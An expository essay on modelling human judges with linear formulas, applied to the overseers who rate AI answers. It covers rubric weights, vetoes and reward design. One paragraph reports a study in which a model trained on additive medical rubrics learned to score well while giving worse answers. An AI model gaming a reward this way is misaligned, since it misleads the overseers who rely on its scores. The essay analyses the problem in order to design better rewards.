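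Kaufmann and Wittmann tried to stay closer to everyday decisions, though they kept a few artificial tasks, such as estimating lengths in an optical illusion. They left out studies in which judges could learn from feedback. Their 35 studies contain 52 tasks and 1,110 models (532 of experts and 578 of novices). The mean gain, weighted by the number of judges, was .07, with a 95% interval from .01 to .13. They report that the models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their task-by-task results show a gain in 35, a loss in 11 and no difference to two decimal places in 6.

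In a largely overlapping set of studies, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, found a mean validity of .39 for judges and .46 for their models. If an overseer with a validity of .39 has to pick the better of two AI answers, and her scores and the true quality are both normally distributed, she will be right about 63% of the time. A model of her with a validity .07 higher will be right about 65% of the time.

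Small improvements can still be worthwhile when there are many decisions. Armstrong describes a two-variable model of production decisions made by an electronics firm's managers. According to Kunreuther, the firm could have carried 25% less inventory and given better service by following the model. In a simulated production problem, none of 86 managers did better than the model of his or her own decisions.

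### The corrected estimate of .23

Kaufmann and her coauthors also give a much larger estimate of the gain, .23, which adjusts for measurement error. Like the correction for Hoffman's two judges, this adjustment estimates what a correlation would be without that error. They corrected for error in the judgments and, where the criterion was a test score or another person's opinion, in the criterion too. When a study had not reported a reliability, as many had not, they used typical values, such as .73 for medical judgments and .90 for judgments in education and psychology. The correction raised the models' mean validity from .46 to .62.

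The .23 gain is the models' corrected validity of .62 minus the judges' uncorrected validity of .39. Subtracting the judges' corrected validity of .45 instead would make the gain .17. This mismatch is a bigger problem than the difference in tasks, which Kaufmann and Wittmann give as the reason .23 is not directly comparable with their .07. The .23 rests on 44 tasks instead of 52, but those 44 also give a gain of .07 before the correction, so the difference in tasks explains little of the increase.

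Even .17 is probably too high. Part of the correction raises G, the judge's knowledge, to make up for noise in the judgments. But by Dawes's argument, noise shrinks all the weights in a captured policy by about the same factor, so it hardly lowers G unless there are few cases. The corrected gain also depends heavily on the assumed reliabilities. In medicine, the correction raised the gain from .01 to .36. The uncorrected .07 is a better guide for a developer who wants to know what modelling overseers is likely to achieve.

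### Experts gain less than novices

In Kaufmann and Wittmann's main analysis, the mean gain was .12 for novices (interval .03 to .20) and .03 for experts (interval −.07 to .10). Karelaia and Hogarth found a similar pattern, with gains of .11 for novices, .05 for people with some training and .01 for experts.

The lens model equation suggests why. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the unmodelled part, C, averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices. Experts more often know something valid that the formula leaves out, and a model of their judgments loses that knowledge. Experts were also more consistent than novices after adjusting for differences between tasks, so a model has less noise to remove.

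The evidence for the split is less clear than the averages suggest. The two intervals overlap, and the experts and novices mostly did different tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only one study, of weather forecasters, in which both groups did the same tasks. The novice average also includes an implausible result from a study in which eight students interviewed people and predicted their scores on an attitude scale. The students' predictions had a validity of .23, so the listed gain of .73 would give their models a validity of .96. Kaufmann and Wittmann's table also cites Camerer's figure of .08 for this study, which is much more plausible. Without the study, the novice gain would be about .10, still well above the figure for experts.

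Kaufmann and Wittmann doubted the split because their corrected estimates showed a larger gain for experts (.22) than for novices (.17). But the 2016 table appears to have swapped the two groups. The 2013 paper gives experts an uncorrected G of .57, a predictability of .68 and a validity of .37, so their gain is .57 × .68 − .37, or about .02. The same calculation for novices is .69 × .77 − .40, or about .13. The 2016 table lists .13 for experts and .02 for novices, and the same swap occurs in every field that has both groups. If the columns are switched back, novices gain more both before and after the correction.

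A developer who pays doctors to check medical answers should therefore expect modelling to save the doctors' time but not make the ratings much more accurate. Modelling raters who have had an hour's training offers a larger gain.

### Finding the cues, and learning from practice

In most studies the researcher gives judges cues that have already been measured. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average gain of .10 in such tasks and .05 in tasks where judges had to find the cues or work out their values themselves. Judges who look for their own cues probably pick up others as well, since C was .13 in those tasks and .03 where the researcher supplied the cues. The difference in gain was still about .04 after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for other task features.

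An overseer who reads an AI answer has to spot for herself that it contains, say, two factual errors. Most policy-capturing experiments are easier because they give participants the cues, so their results probably overstate what a model of her would add. The gain was also smaller where cues overlapped heavily (.04) than where they were uncorrelated (.11), and the cues in real answers usually overlap.

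The opportunity to learn over many trials reduced the gain by about .06 in a regression that allowed for two other differences between the studies. The raw averages show a larger gain in studies where judges could learn (.10) than in those where they could not (.07), but the learning studies also had more predictable criteria and a smaller unmodelled part, both of which increase the gain.

Karelaia and Hogarth also compared kinds of feedback. With outcome feedback, judges learn the right answer after each case. With cognitive feedback, they see their own weights, in effect their captured policy. With task information, they learn how the cues relate to the criterion. Validity rose by .29 on average with task information, .21 with cognitive feedback and .15 with outcome feedback, but it also rose by .26 with no feedback. These averages are hard to compare because the judges who received task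 information started from the lowest validity and had the most room to improve.

After adjusting for starting levels and other differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found a reliable benefit only from task information. That benefit appeared in the product of knowledge and consistency, but not reliably in validity. Showing an overseer only her captured policy is therefore unlikely to make her more accurate. She also needs to know which of her weights are wrong, and the developer can't tell her that without some answers of known quality.

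### Tasks where the judges did as well or better

The averages cover very different results. The table gives some of the gains and losses that Kaufmann and Wittmann list.

| Task | Judges | Model's validity minus judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate marathon runners' times (four versions) | 103 students | .16 to .24 |
| Predict first-year graduate grades | 98 graduate students | .17 |
| Assess the probability of coronary artery disease | 9 physicians | .07 |
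| Predict corporate bankruptcy | 43 loan officers | .03 |
| Forecast temperature and precipitation (four tasks) | 4 forecasters | .00 |
| Forecast hail from radar | 7 meteorologists | −.01 |
| Decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant | 40 general practitioners | −.05 |
| Detect theft from polygraph charts | 6 experienced interpreters | −.06 |
| Predict the success of insurance salesmen | 16 agency managers | −.08 |
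| Estimate IQ from Rorschach responses (two results) | 10 clinicians | −.17 and −.14 |

The forecasters' temperature predictions correlated .96 with the actual temperatures, so a model had almost no noise to remove. Their precipitation forecasts were less accurate, with a validity of a little over .70, but modelling did not improve those either. Even judges with low validity can match or beat models of themselves. The polygraph interpreters, whose validity was only .23, did better than their models.

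The type of task doesn't reliably predict whether the judge or the model will be more accurate. The clinicians who estimated IQ from Rorschach responses were much more accurate than their models, and so were five students who did the same task, which means experience can't explain the clinicians' advantage. Hammond's ten clinicians also estimated IQ from the Rorschach, but their models were more accurate than they were by .05.

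Whether a model beats the person it copies sometimes depends on how the analyst codes the cues. Libby concluded in 1976 that loan officers predicted bankruptcy better than their models did. As Armstrong recounts, Goldberg noticed that some of the financial cues were severely skewed, with a few extreme values. After he transformed them, the share of comparisons that the models won rose from 23% to 72%. A developer whose model of an overseer does badly should check for skewed cues before concluding that the overseer knows something the cues leave out. The length of AI answers, for instance, could easily be skewed.

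### Tests on new cases and missing studies

Both large syntheses calculate a model's validity from the cases used to fit it, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can really test it. The risk is greatest with many cues and few cases. In one study, psychologists and psychiatrists predicted violence among 40 patients from 19 cues. A formula with 19 weights can reproduce some of what a clinician noticed about those patients, even if no cue records it, and this will not carry over to other patients. Goldberg's average gain shrank only slightly on new cases, but he had 861 patients and 11 cues.

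Armstrong's review is smaller, but it separates the two kinds of test. The models did better in eight of its 11 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. Five of the 11 tested the model on the same cases used to build it. Armstrong rated the results of the other six as three large gains, one modest gain, one negligible difference and one small loss.

Two of the three large gains come from very small samples. In one, Dawes modelled the committee that admitted doctoral students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The model's correlation with later success was about twice the committee's, but he had only 19 students to test it on. In the other, researchers modelled three job interviewers and compared the predictions with supervisors' ratings of 57 people the company had hired. The models were much better than two of the interviewers and tied with the third.

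The models did worse than the people they were modelled on in only one study, which had by far the largest sample. In the Israeli military, 116 interviewers rated 26,197 conscripts on their chances of success, and the researchers checked the ratings against disciplinary offences over three years. The interviewers' ratings had a validity of .230, and their models' had .216. Armstrong points out that the interviewers gave credit for independence, which one would not expect to prevent disciplinary trouble, and that the models applied this mistaken rule consistently. That would lower the validity of both, but it doesn't explain why the interviewers did better. They had met the conscripts and may have noticed things that the models' six cues left out.

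Reviewers sometimes disagree about whether a study found a gain or a loss. For the study that tested insurance managers on 160 new salesmen, Armstrong reports small gains from modelling the managers, while Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate the loss of .08 shown in the table.

Unpublished studies could also distort the averages. Kaufmann and Wittmann checked for this with trim-and-fill, a method that assumes results should scatter evenly around their mean and adds imaginary results where some seem to be missing. It added 12 tasks, which raised the mean gain to .10, so the check gave no sign that unpublished failures are inflating the average. But this is weak evidence either way, because real differences between tasks can also make the scatter uneven, and these tasks differ a great deal.

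Kaufmann and Wittmann's synthesis appears to be the latest on the gain itself, though researchers have since studied related questions. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, compared experts' judgments with randomly weighted formulas. Kaufmann, in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy*, updated the estimates of how accurately teachers judge their students' achievement but did not examine whether models of the teachers would be more accurate.

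### When the criterion is another judgment

Overseers often rate qualities such as helpfulness or fairness, for which the only available criterion is someone else's considered opinion. Only four of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks had a subjective criterion. The mean gain on those four tasks was .03, with an interval from −.19 to .25, which is too wide to show whether models help or harm.

In the first of these tasks, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and the researchers compared their ratings with another physician's. The models gained .08. In the second, the antidepressant task, an expert on the prescribing guidelines supplied the right answers, and the models lost .05. In the third, Dawes's admissions committee, faculty ratings were the criterion, and the gain was .06. In the fourth, 22 students decided which of two bags a series of chips had come from, and the models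 gained .15.

The bag task is a probability puzzle and has little in common with rating an essay or a summary. Without it, the average for the other three tasks, again weighted by number of judges, is about −.02. That figure mostly reflects the 40 general practitioners, so it does not prove that modelling makes subjective ratings worse. But developers who expect a gain on such ratings are relying on results from tasks with objective answers, where Kaufmann and Wittmann found a mean gain of .08.

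### Why the evidence on actuarial models is different

A much larger literature compares human judgment with statistical formulas in general, and people often cite it in support of bootstrapping. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formal methods of combining the data were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, the formal methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. The advantage held regardless of the clinicians' experience.

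Most of these formulas are actuarial models, which are fitted to recorded outcomes rather than to a judge's decisions. The two kinds of model are easily confused. Even Kaufmann and Wittmann call Meehl's 1954 book, which reviewed 20 comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction, the first systematic review of bootstrapping. An actuarial model can correct a judge's mistaken weights, whether the judge is an expert or a novice, whereas a captured policy keeps them. This may be why experience made no difference in Grove and colleagues' analysis but seems to matter for bootstrapping.

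Armstrong argues that the actuarial literature still supports bootstrapping indirectly. If actuarial models are more accurate than judges, and their accuracy doesn't depend much on the exact weights, then a formula with the judge's weights should also be more accurate than the judge. But the weights did matter for Goldberg's clinicians, who would have gained far more from better weights than from greater consistency.

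## Does the judge's knowledge matter, or would almost any weights do?

Armstrong's premise that the exact weights in a formula matter little comes from work that Robyn Dawes began in 1972 and published in full with Bernard Corrigan in 1974. The same work raises a problem for policy capturing, which is supposed to preserve what an overseer knows about how much each cue should count. If arbitrary weights predict just as well, a developer has no reason to fit a formula to her judgments.

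### Random weights

In 1972 Dawes wrote "I was wrong" about his earlier view that bootstrapping works by removing the judge's lapses. He had begun to wonder whether linear formulas beat judges whatever their weights, and had a research assistant test the idea. The assistant set each cue's weight by drawing a random number from a normal distribution and dropping any minus sign. Dawes had already coded each cue so that higher values pointed to a higher criterion. The weights therefore had the right signs but were otherwise arbitrary. The assistant built 10,000 such formulas for each dataset.

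Dawes calls any formula "improper" if its weights were not chosen to predict the criterion as well as possible. Captured policies, random weights and equal weights are all improper. The table gives the validities for three of his five comparisons. The first uses Goldberg's 29 clinicians. In the second, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten measures. The third is the study of the Oregon admissions committee, which used later faculty ratings as the criterion.

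| Source of the prediction | Psychosis or neurosis | Grades at Illinois | Faculty ratings at Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | .28 | .33 | .19 |
| Models of the judges | .31 | .50 | .25 |
| Random weights (average) | .30 | .51 | .39 |
| Equal weights | .34 | .60 | .48 |
| Regression on the criterion, tested on new cases | .46 | .57 | .38 |
| Optimal weights for these cases | .46 | .69 | .54 |

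A captured policy and a random formula are both perfectly consistent, so any difference between them must come from the weights. The judges' weights were about as good as random ones in the first two datasets and worse in the third, although the committee's validity there was estimated from only 23 students. In the ellipse experiment, the judges' weights did better than random ones (.89 against .84). Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five comparisons. For the psychiatric patients, they even matched the model of the clinicians' pooled ratings.

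The choice of weights can still matter. For Goldberg's clinicians, regression did much better than equal weights, with 861 patients from which to estimate 11 weights. At Illinois, regression had 90 students for ten weights, and equal weights did slightly better on new cases. Dawes thought regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue to outperform equal weights.

### Why different weights give similar answers

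Take two standardised cues, X and Y, with a correlation of r. One formula scores each case as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y, so they disagree about which cue should count double. The covariance between the two scores is 4 + 5r, and each score has a variance of 5 + 4r. The correlation between the formulas is therefore

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

This is .80 if the cues are uncorrelated, but if they correlate .50, it is .93 and the two formulas rank most cases in nearly the same order.

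The effect on validity is similar. Suppose that X and Y correlate .50 with each other, that X correlates .50 with the criterion, and that Y correlates .30 with it. The best formula gives X seven times the weight of Y and has a validity of .50. Equal weights have a validity of .46, and a formula that gives Y twice the weight of X has a validity of .42. Giving Y the wrong sign does much more damage, with X − Y having a validity of only .20.

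Equal weights are also necessarily more valid than the average random formula. Averaging the scores of many formulas that each have some validity gives a more valid score than the typical formula does, and the average of all the random formulas is the equal-weights formula.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, worked out how much accuracy equal weights lose. Suppose that each cue's true standardised weight is equally likely to be anywhere between .25 and .75, and that the analyst sets every weight to .5. The expected loss per cue is the variance of a number drawn evenly from that range, which is 1/48. With three uncorrelated cues, the formula would lose about 6% of the criterion's variance. (Wainer's published figure is half as large because of a slip in the proof.)

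Rankings of AI systems can be just as insensitive to the weights. *DSAEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on data-science problems, scores each agent's reasoning, code and final results. Its developers ranked 13 agents under 66 different weightings of these scores, including some that ignored one or two of them. Each ranking correlated at least .94 with the default one, and the same agent came first in 60 of the 66. Agents that score well on one of the three presumably score well on the others too.

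### What the judge still contributes

Someone still has to choose the cues, measure them and decide whether a higher value of each is better or worse. Dawes argued that experts are good at this but bad at combining the cues. His best example is a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded predicted survival.

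A developer could use overseers in the same way, to count the factual errors in an answer, check its sources and note whether it addresses the question. Wainer's recipe would then be enough. The developer would drop any cue whose direction is unclear, orient the rest so that higher is better, standardise them and add them up. Answer length might have to be dropped, since overseers may disagree about whether longer answers are better.

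Without standardising, a cue with a wider spread has more influence on the total, as with the instructor's three statistics tests. Developers now face this problem with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks an answer against. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the model may correctly separate answers that meet a criterion from those that don't, but with a larger gap in scores for some criteria than for others. The criteria with larger gaps then have more influence on the total, even when all the criteria have equal weights.

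### A later test with hiring experts

Yu and Kuncel repeated the random-weights test on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, tests and group exercises. Each candidate had ratings on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and an assessor had combined these into an overall rating. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of the candidate's job performance.

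Yu and Kuncel drew random positive weights in two ways, 10,000 times each. In one version, they applied the same weights to every candidate. In the other, they drew new weights for each candidate, which imitates a judge with no stable policy.

| Source of the prediction | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
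| Same random weights for all candidates | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Simple sum of the ratings | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Optimal weights for these candidates | .25 | .40 | .30 |

At Company A, 77% of the consistent random formulas beat the experts. In both samples from Company B, all 10,000 did. The experts there were hardly more accurate than weights that changed with every candidate.

These results are strong evidence for consistency but weaker evidence about the role of the experts' knowledge. Yu and Kuncel did not fit models of the assessors, so we don't know whether the assessors' own weights, applied consistently, would have beaten random ones. They also had to pool the 23 to 30 assessors in each sample because most had judged too few candidates to analyse separately. Some assessors may have been much better than the average. The random formulas also depended on human skill, because people had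 produced the seven ratings they combined.

### Opposed cues and dominant cues

The similarity between scores from different weights depends on cues that don't conflict. In the two-cue example, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y falls to .50 when the correlation between the cues, r, is −.50, and to zero when r is −.80.

McClelland (1978) argues in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* that people who need to choose the best option usually face cues that conflict. They can reject any option that is worse than another on every cue without using a formula. Among the options left, any that is better than another on one cue must be worse on a different cue. McClelland estimates that, with two cues, the correlation between them among these remaining options is typically between −.7 and −1. If that correlation is −.93 and the true weights are 3 to 1, equal weights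 account for only about an eighth of the variance in the options' true value.

Dawes and McClelland draw opposite lessons from the same case. In the 1970s, Denver's policymakers could not agree on new ammunition for the police. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had experts rate 80 bullets on how well they stopped an attacker and how much harm they did, and then gave the policymakers' aims equal weight. The city accepted the highest-scoring bullet, and Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights. But McClelland points out that stopping power and low risk of injury correlated −.98, so the choice depended heavily on the weights. Someone who gave stopping power 70% of the weight would get only 65% of the possible value from the bullet chosen by equal weights.

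A developer who picks the best of many AI answers is in a similar position. Across all answers, helpfulness and caution may go together, because bad answers tend to lack both. Among the best answers to a risky medical question, the more helpful ones may be less cautious, and the developer then has to know how overseers would trade off the two.

Rough knowledge of the weights may be enough. In McClelland's example of choosing among 24 cars on 11 attributes, equal weights selected a car that scored 13% lower than the best one under an automobile club's weights. Weights based only on the rank order of the attributes selected the best car. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, examined pairs of cases in 51 real datasets. On average, the signs of the weights alone determined which case a linear formula would score higher in 25% of pairs, and the signs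 and rank order together determined it in 58%. A captured policy could therefore be useful even if it only put the cues in the right order.

The order matters most when one cue should dominate. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. Under equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than the correct one. They had a language model compare the importance of the criteria two at a time and derived weights from the comparisons. On six benchmarks, these weights picked the preferred answer more often than equal weights did, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The gain may be slightly overstated, because they chose the method's settings separately for each benchmark. When they asked a model directly for numerical weights, the results ranged from 0.9 points worse to 0.8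 points better.

### When one flaw should outweigh everything else

Many safety judgments include a veto. An overseer will reject an answer that contains instructions for making a poison, however clear and well sourced the answer is. But in a weighted sum, enough merits can make up for any flaw. The instructions for writing rubrics in *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, limit weights to between −3 and +3. An error that makes an answer "actively harmful" can therefore subtract at most 3 points, the same number that one critically important merit adds.

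Fitting the weights to an overseer's judgments may not solve this. Suppose she gives excellent answers 90 and poor ones 20, but gives 0 to any answer with dangerous content. If dangerous answers are rare, and half are otherwise excellent and half otherwise poor, the regression will subtract about 55 points for danger, the average of the 90 and 20 she takes off. An excellent but dangerous answer then scores 35 and a harmless poor one 20, although she would rank the harmless one higher. A large enough penalty set by hand would correct the order, as would a separate check that rejects dangerous answers before the formula scores them.

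A high correlation can hide a formula's failure to catch a rare but serious flaw. Suppose a flaw occurs in 1% of answers and lowers their quality by two standard deviations. A formula that ignores the flaw but gets everything else right will still have a validity of .98. In 1978, Remus and Jenicke objected to Dawes's work on the grounds that correlations don't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Dawes replied that most decisions involve choosing the better of several options, which depends on ranking them well, and that his critics had not said how bad each mistake was. His reply works for choosing graduate students but is much weaker for an overseer who has to block dangerous answers, because one miss may do far more harm than many needless refusals.

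*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a weighted sum can go wrong in medicine. The researchers edited a language model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them with a rubric. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, while naming one more item from the checklist raised it by 7.3. They then trained the model to score well on such rubrics. Its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and applied by another AI model, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Changing the rubric's weights left it at 25.3. When they grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, it reached 34.9. Having the AI judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked about as well (36.7), so the problem was adding up separate criteria, and all-or-nothing groups were not the only way to fix it.

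Other developers build the veto directly into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) covers a related case, where one criterion depends on another. For example, clear dosing instructions are worth nothing if the answer recommends the wrong drug. The method adjusts each criterion's score for the criteria it depends on, then adds up the adjusted scores.

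Dawes and Mark Gold partly answered the problem of vetoes. They showed that when cues contain measurement error, the best boundary between cases that pass an all-or-nothing rule and cases that fail it is closer to a straight line. So if a detector for dangerous content is unreliable, a weighted sum may classify answers about as well as a strict cutoff. But they chose the boundary by counting wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected cases as equally bad.

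Policy capturing is also a poor way to discover vetoes. If a severe flaw occurs in 1% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example. Developers need to ask overseers which flaws should block an answer, and then test the overseers on constructed answers that combine those flaws with many merits.

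## Does a good fit show how the judge reasons?

A weighted sum can fit an overseer's judgments closely even if it leaves out a veto she uses, so a close fit doesn't show how she reaches them. This matters little if a developer only wants to predict her scores, but it matters more if the developer reads the weights as her reasons and asks her to stop rewarding long answers because the model puts weight on length.

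### Hoffman's minerals

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate (CaCO₃), but optical tests show that they are different crystals. Aragonite can turn into calcite over time, and mineralogists call the resulting calcite a paramorph of the aragonite. Hoffman compared a regression fitted to judgments to the chemical formula. The regression accounts for many of the judge's properties, but other tests might still reveal differences between two judges with the same regression.

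He made the same point with arithmetic. Suppose a judge's ratings follow the formula X + Y. As long as the sum is not negative, they also follow √(X² + Y² + 2XY), because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². If X is 3 and Y is 4, addition gives 7, and the second formula gives the square root of 9 + 16 + 24, which is also 7. Within that range, no number of judgments could show which formula the judge uses. The formulas give different results only when the sum is negative. With −3 and −4, addition gives −7 and the root gives 7.

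Hoffman used "mental process" to mean only a functional relationship between the information a judge receives and the judgments the judge makes. He considered a process adequately described once a model predicted the judgments well, whether or not the model resembled anything inside the judge. He also wrote that even perfect prediction would not mean that a researcher had "discovered" the mental process.

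These views are consistent if prediction is the only aim. But Hoffman also made the stronger claim that his relative weights showed how important each cue was to a judge. If length is important to an overseer, changing the length of an answer should change her score, but a formula can predict her scores well and still be wrong about the effect of that change.

### A psychologist's account of his own rules

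Hoffman could test one judge's explanation. For a 1957 dissertation, Martin had interviewed five counselling psychologists about how they judged people's sociability from eight scales of a personality questionnaire. One of them, Psychologist D, gave a detailed account. For a high rating, he wanted at least two of three scales (exhibitionism, dominance and heterosexuality) to be well above average. He treated the change and affiliation scales as a pair, which counted only if both were quite high or both quite low.

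Hoffman turned this account into a formula. He kept four of the scales, replaced the other four with two products (change times affiliation, and succorance times deference), and transformed all six so that scores near the average counted for little. He then fitted the weights by regression. The formula's predictions correlated .88 with D's ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum of the eight scales correlated .91. Hoffman corrected both figures for overfitting.

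The result shows that a formula modelled on a judge's own explanation can fit less well than one that ignores it. It doesn't prove that D misunderstood himself, because D had said that the scales contributed "whether singly or in pairs", and Hoffman's formula included four of them only as products. A fairer test would have kept all eight scales and added the products to them.

Hoffman also asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. D gave both of his pairs more points than the regression did, and Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. He added that a computer using the fitted weights would reproduce D's ratings better than D could by following his stated weights. Regression guarantees some such advantage because it picks the weights that fit best. Hoffman called his generalisations "perhaps reckless" given a sample of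 one and no error margins on the weights.

He made the same comparison for the two judges of intelligence whose fits were .948 and .829. The judge with the .829 fit stated weights close to the fitted ones. The judge with the .948 fit, whose ratings a weighted sum reproduced almost perfectly, stated weights that were far from the fitted ones on three of the nine cues. So a formula can match a person's judgments very closely even when that person describes the weights badly.

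### How a formula can fit a rule it does not contain

Correlated cues are one source of misleading weights. Hoffman considered a judge who sees people's high-school records and their fathers' IQs, which tend to go together, but estimates the people's intelligence from the school records alone. He argued that the father's IQ would get a relative weight of zero. His argument holds only if the analyst has coded the high-school record.

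Suppose an overseer rewards thoroughness, which nobody coded as a variable, and length correlates .80 with thoroughness. Even if she is perfectly consistent and ignores length, a formula based on length alone will correlate .80 with her scores. It will do as well on new answers of the same kind, because longer answers will still tend to be more thorough.

A linear formula can also fit a rule that isn't linear, as it did in the ellipse experiment. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, using five simulated judges who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Because the researchers had written the judges' rules, they knew what a faithful model should contain. One judge gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents, whether one or five,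 and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years. The judge then compared the totals, with some random noise added.

The researchers compared logistic regression with a model of their own that can learn such thresholds. In their model, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

P(A over B) = σ( Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(Bᵢ) )

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the patients' values on feature i, hᵢ converts that value into points, and σ turns the difference in points into a probability. In logistic regression, hᵢ is just a weight multiplied by the value. Cousins and colleagues let it be any function that never reverses direction, so it can be a step at six years.

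For this judge, logistic regression predicted 74% of the held-out choices, and the researchers' own model predicted 76%. Neither could have come close to 100%, because the noise reverses about 16% of choices between patients one point apart and decides every tie. Averaged over all five simulated judges, the figures were 85% and 89%. A developer who saw only the 85% would have little reason to suspect that the regression had the wrong kind of rule, one that adds points for every extra dependent, which this judge never does.

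Judges may also use far fewer cues than the formula contains. In *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) note that people have difficulty applying a linear rule with more than about three cues, and that they often avoid trade-offs. One simple alternative is to compare two options on the most predictive cue and use the next cue only if they tie. When Hogarth and Karelaia compared two linear models and three simple rules on choices between two options with three cues, the models disagreed on only 8% to 30% of cases. In a study with 50 choices, about 4 to 15 could therefore distinguish such models, and the judge's own inconsistency would make some of those unreliable.

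The best-known evidence for simple rules comes from bail decisions. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Mandeep Dhami found that a simple rule predicted the decisions of two courts better than a more complex model built on the principles of due process. Under the simple rule, the court checks what the prosecution requested, what the previous bench decided and what the police decided. If any of these was punitive, the court is punitive too. Otherwise it grants bail without conditions. Dhami called this reliance on other people's decisions "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

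A weighted sum can copy the rule exactly, by counting one point for each punitive decision and treating any total of one or more as a reason to be punitive. The rule's good fit therefore doesn't show that the courts follow it without weighing anything. The study is strong evidence about which cues the courts depended on, and weaker evidence about how they combined them. For a defendant, the choice of cues is probably more worrying than how the courts combined them.

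The simple rule does not always outperform weighing models. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) compared them on 639 traffic court case files, letting each model select its own number of variables and testing it on cases not used to fit it. The study did not reproduce Dhami's finding. Studies of courts also tend to pool many people's decisions, so a rule could fit a court's record without describing how any one person there decides. *On getting inside the judge's mind* (Dhami and Belton) acknowledges the objection that such studies have not pinpointed the psychological processes of any particular judge.

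Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a similarly mixed record. Lafond, Roberge-Valliere and colleagues, in *Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task*, modelled people in a simulated naval air-defence exercise. Trees fitted their classifications and predicted new ones better than logistic regression did. In the kidney research, logistic regression did better. Cousins and colleagues modelled 15 people in one study and 40 in another, and logistic regression predicted 90% and 89% of their choices, compared with 83% and 79% for trees. This difference is not good evidence that people in the naval exercise reasoned through a series of questions while those in the kidney studies added up weighted factors, because the tasks, the amounts of data and the ways of building the trees also differed.

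### Two descriptions of one process

Defenders of regression reply that a formula and a series of steps need not conflict. Researchers study the steps through process tracing, which records how a judgment unfolds, for example by having the judge think aloud or by tracking which information she looks at. Benjamin Kleinmuntz used diagnosticians' spoken reports to write programs that worked through a branching series of questions. In 1979 he, Hillel Einhorn and Don Kleinmuntz argued that process tracing and regression can describe the same process at different levels of detail. Hogarth and Karelaia rely on this argument when they model people "as if" they used a linear formula. They regard the formula as a higher-level summary compatible with several underlying processes.

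An invented overseer shows what the summary keeps and what it loses. She starts every answer at 80 points and checks whether it cites a source. If it does, she takes off 10 points for a factual error. If it doesn't, she takes off 30. Suppose that she scores equal numbers of answers with and without a source, and with and without an error. The regression gives

J = 75 + 10 × source − 20 × error

and its predictions correlate .91 with her scores. The weights are correct as averages. An error costs 20 points on average, and answers with a source score 10 points higher on average. But she never gives an error-free answer anything for citing a source, so the formula is wrong about what would happen if someone added a source to one.

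The weights also depend on the mix of answers. If only one answer in ten contains an error, and errors are equally common with and without a source, the weight on sources falls from 10 to 2, although the overseer judges answers just as she did before. A description of her steps would apply to both sets of answers. A developer who has only the regression might think she had stopped caring about sources.

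With enough judgments, an analyst can sometimes detect such departures from a weighted sum. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, reanalyzed the ratings that Goldberg's 29 clinicians had made from MMPI profiles. He added one term to each clinician's formula, measuring how widely a patient's scores scatter around their average. For example, two patients might have the same average score, one with two moderate scores and the other with one very high score and one low one. A clinician who adds up the scores will rate them the same, but one who gives more weight to whichever score looks worse will rate the second patient as more psychotic, and the scatter term will be positive.

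The term was statistically significant for 25 of the 29 clinicians and positive on average. It was larger for the 13 staff psychologists (.16) than for the 16 trainees (.11). Ganzach suggested that clinical training teaches people to look for pathology. The two groups hardly differed in their ordinary weights or accuracy.

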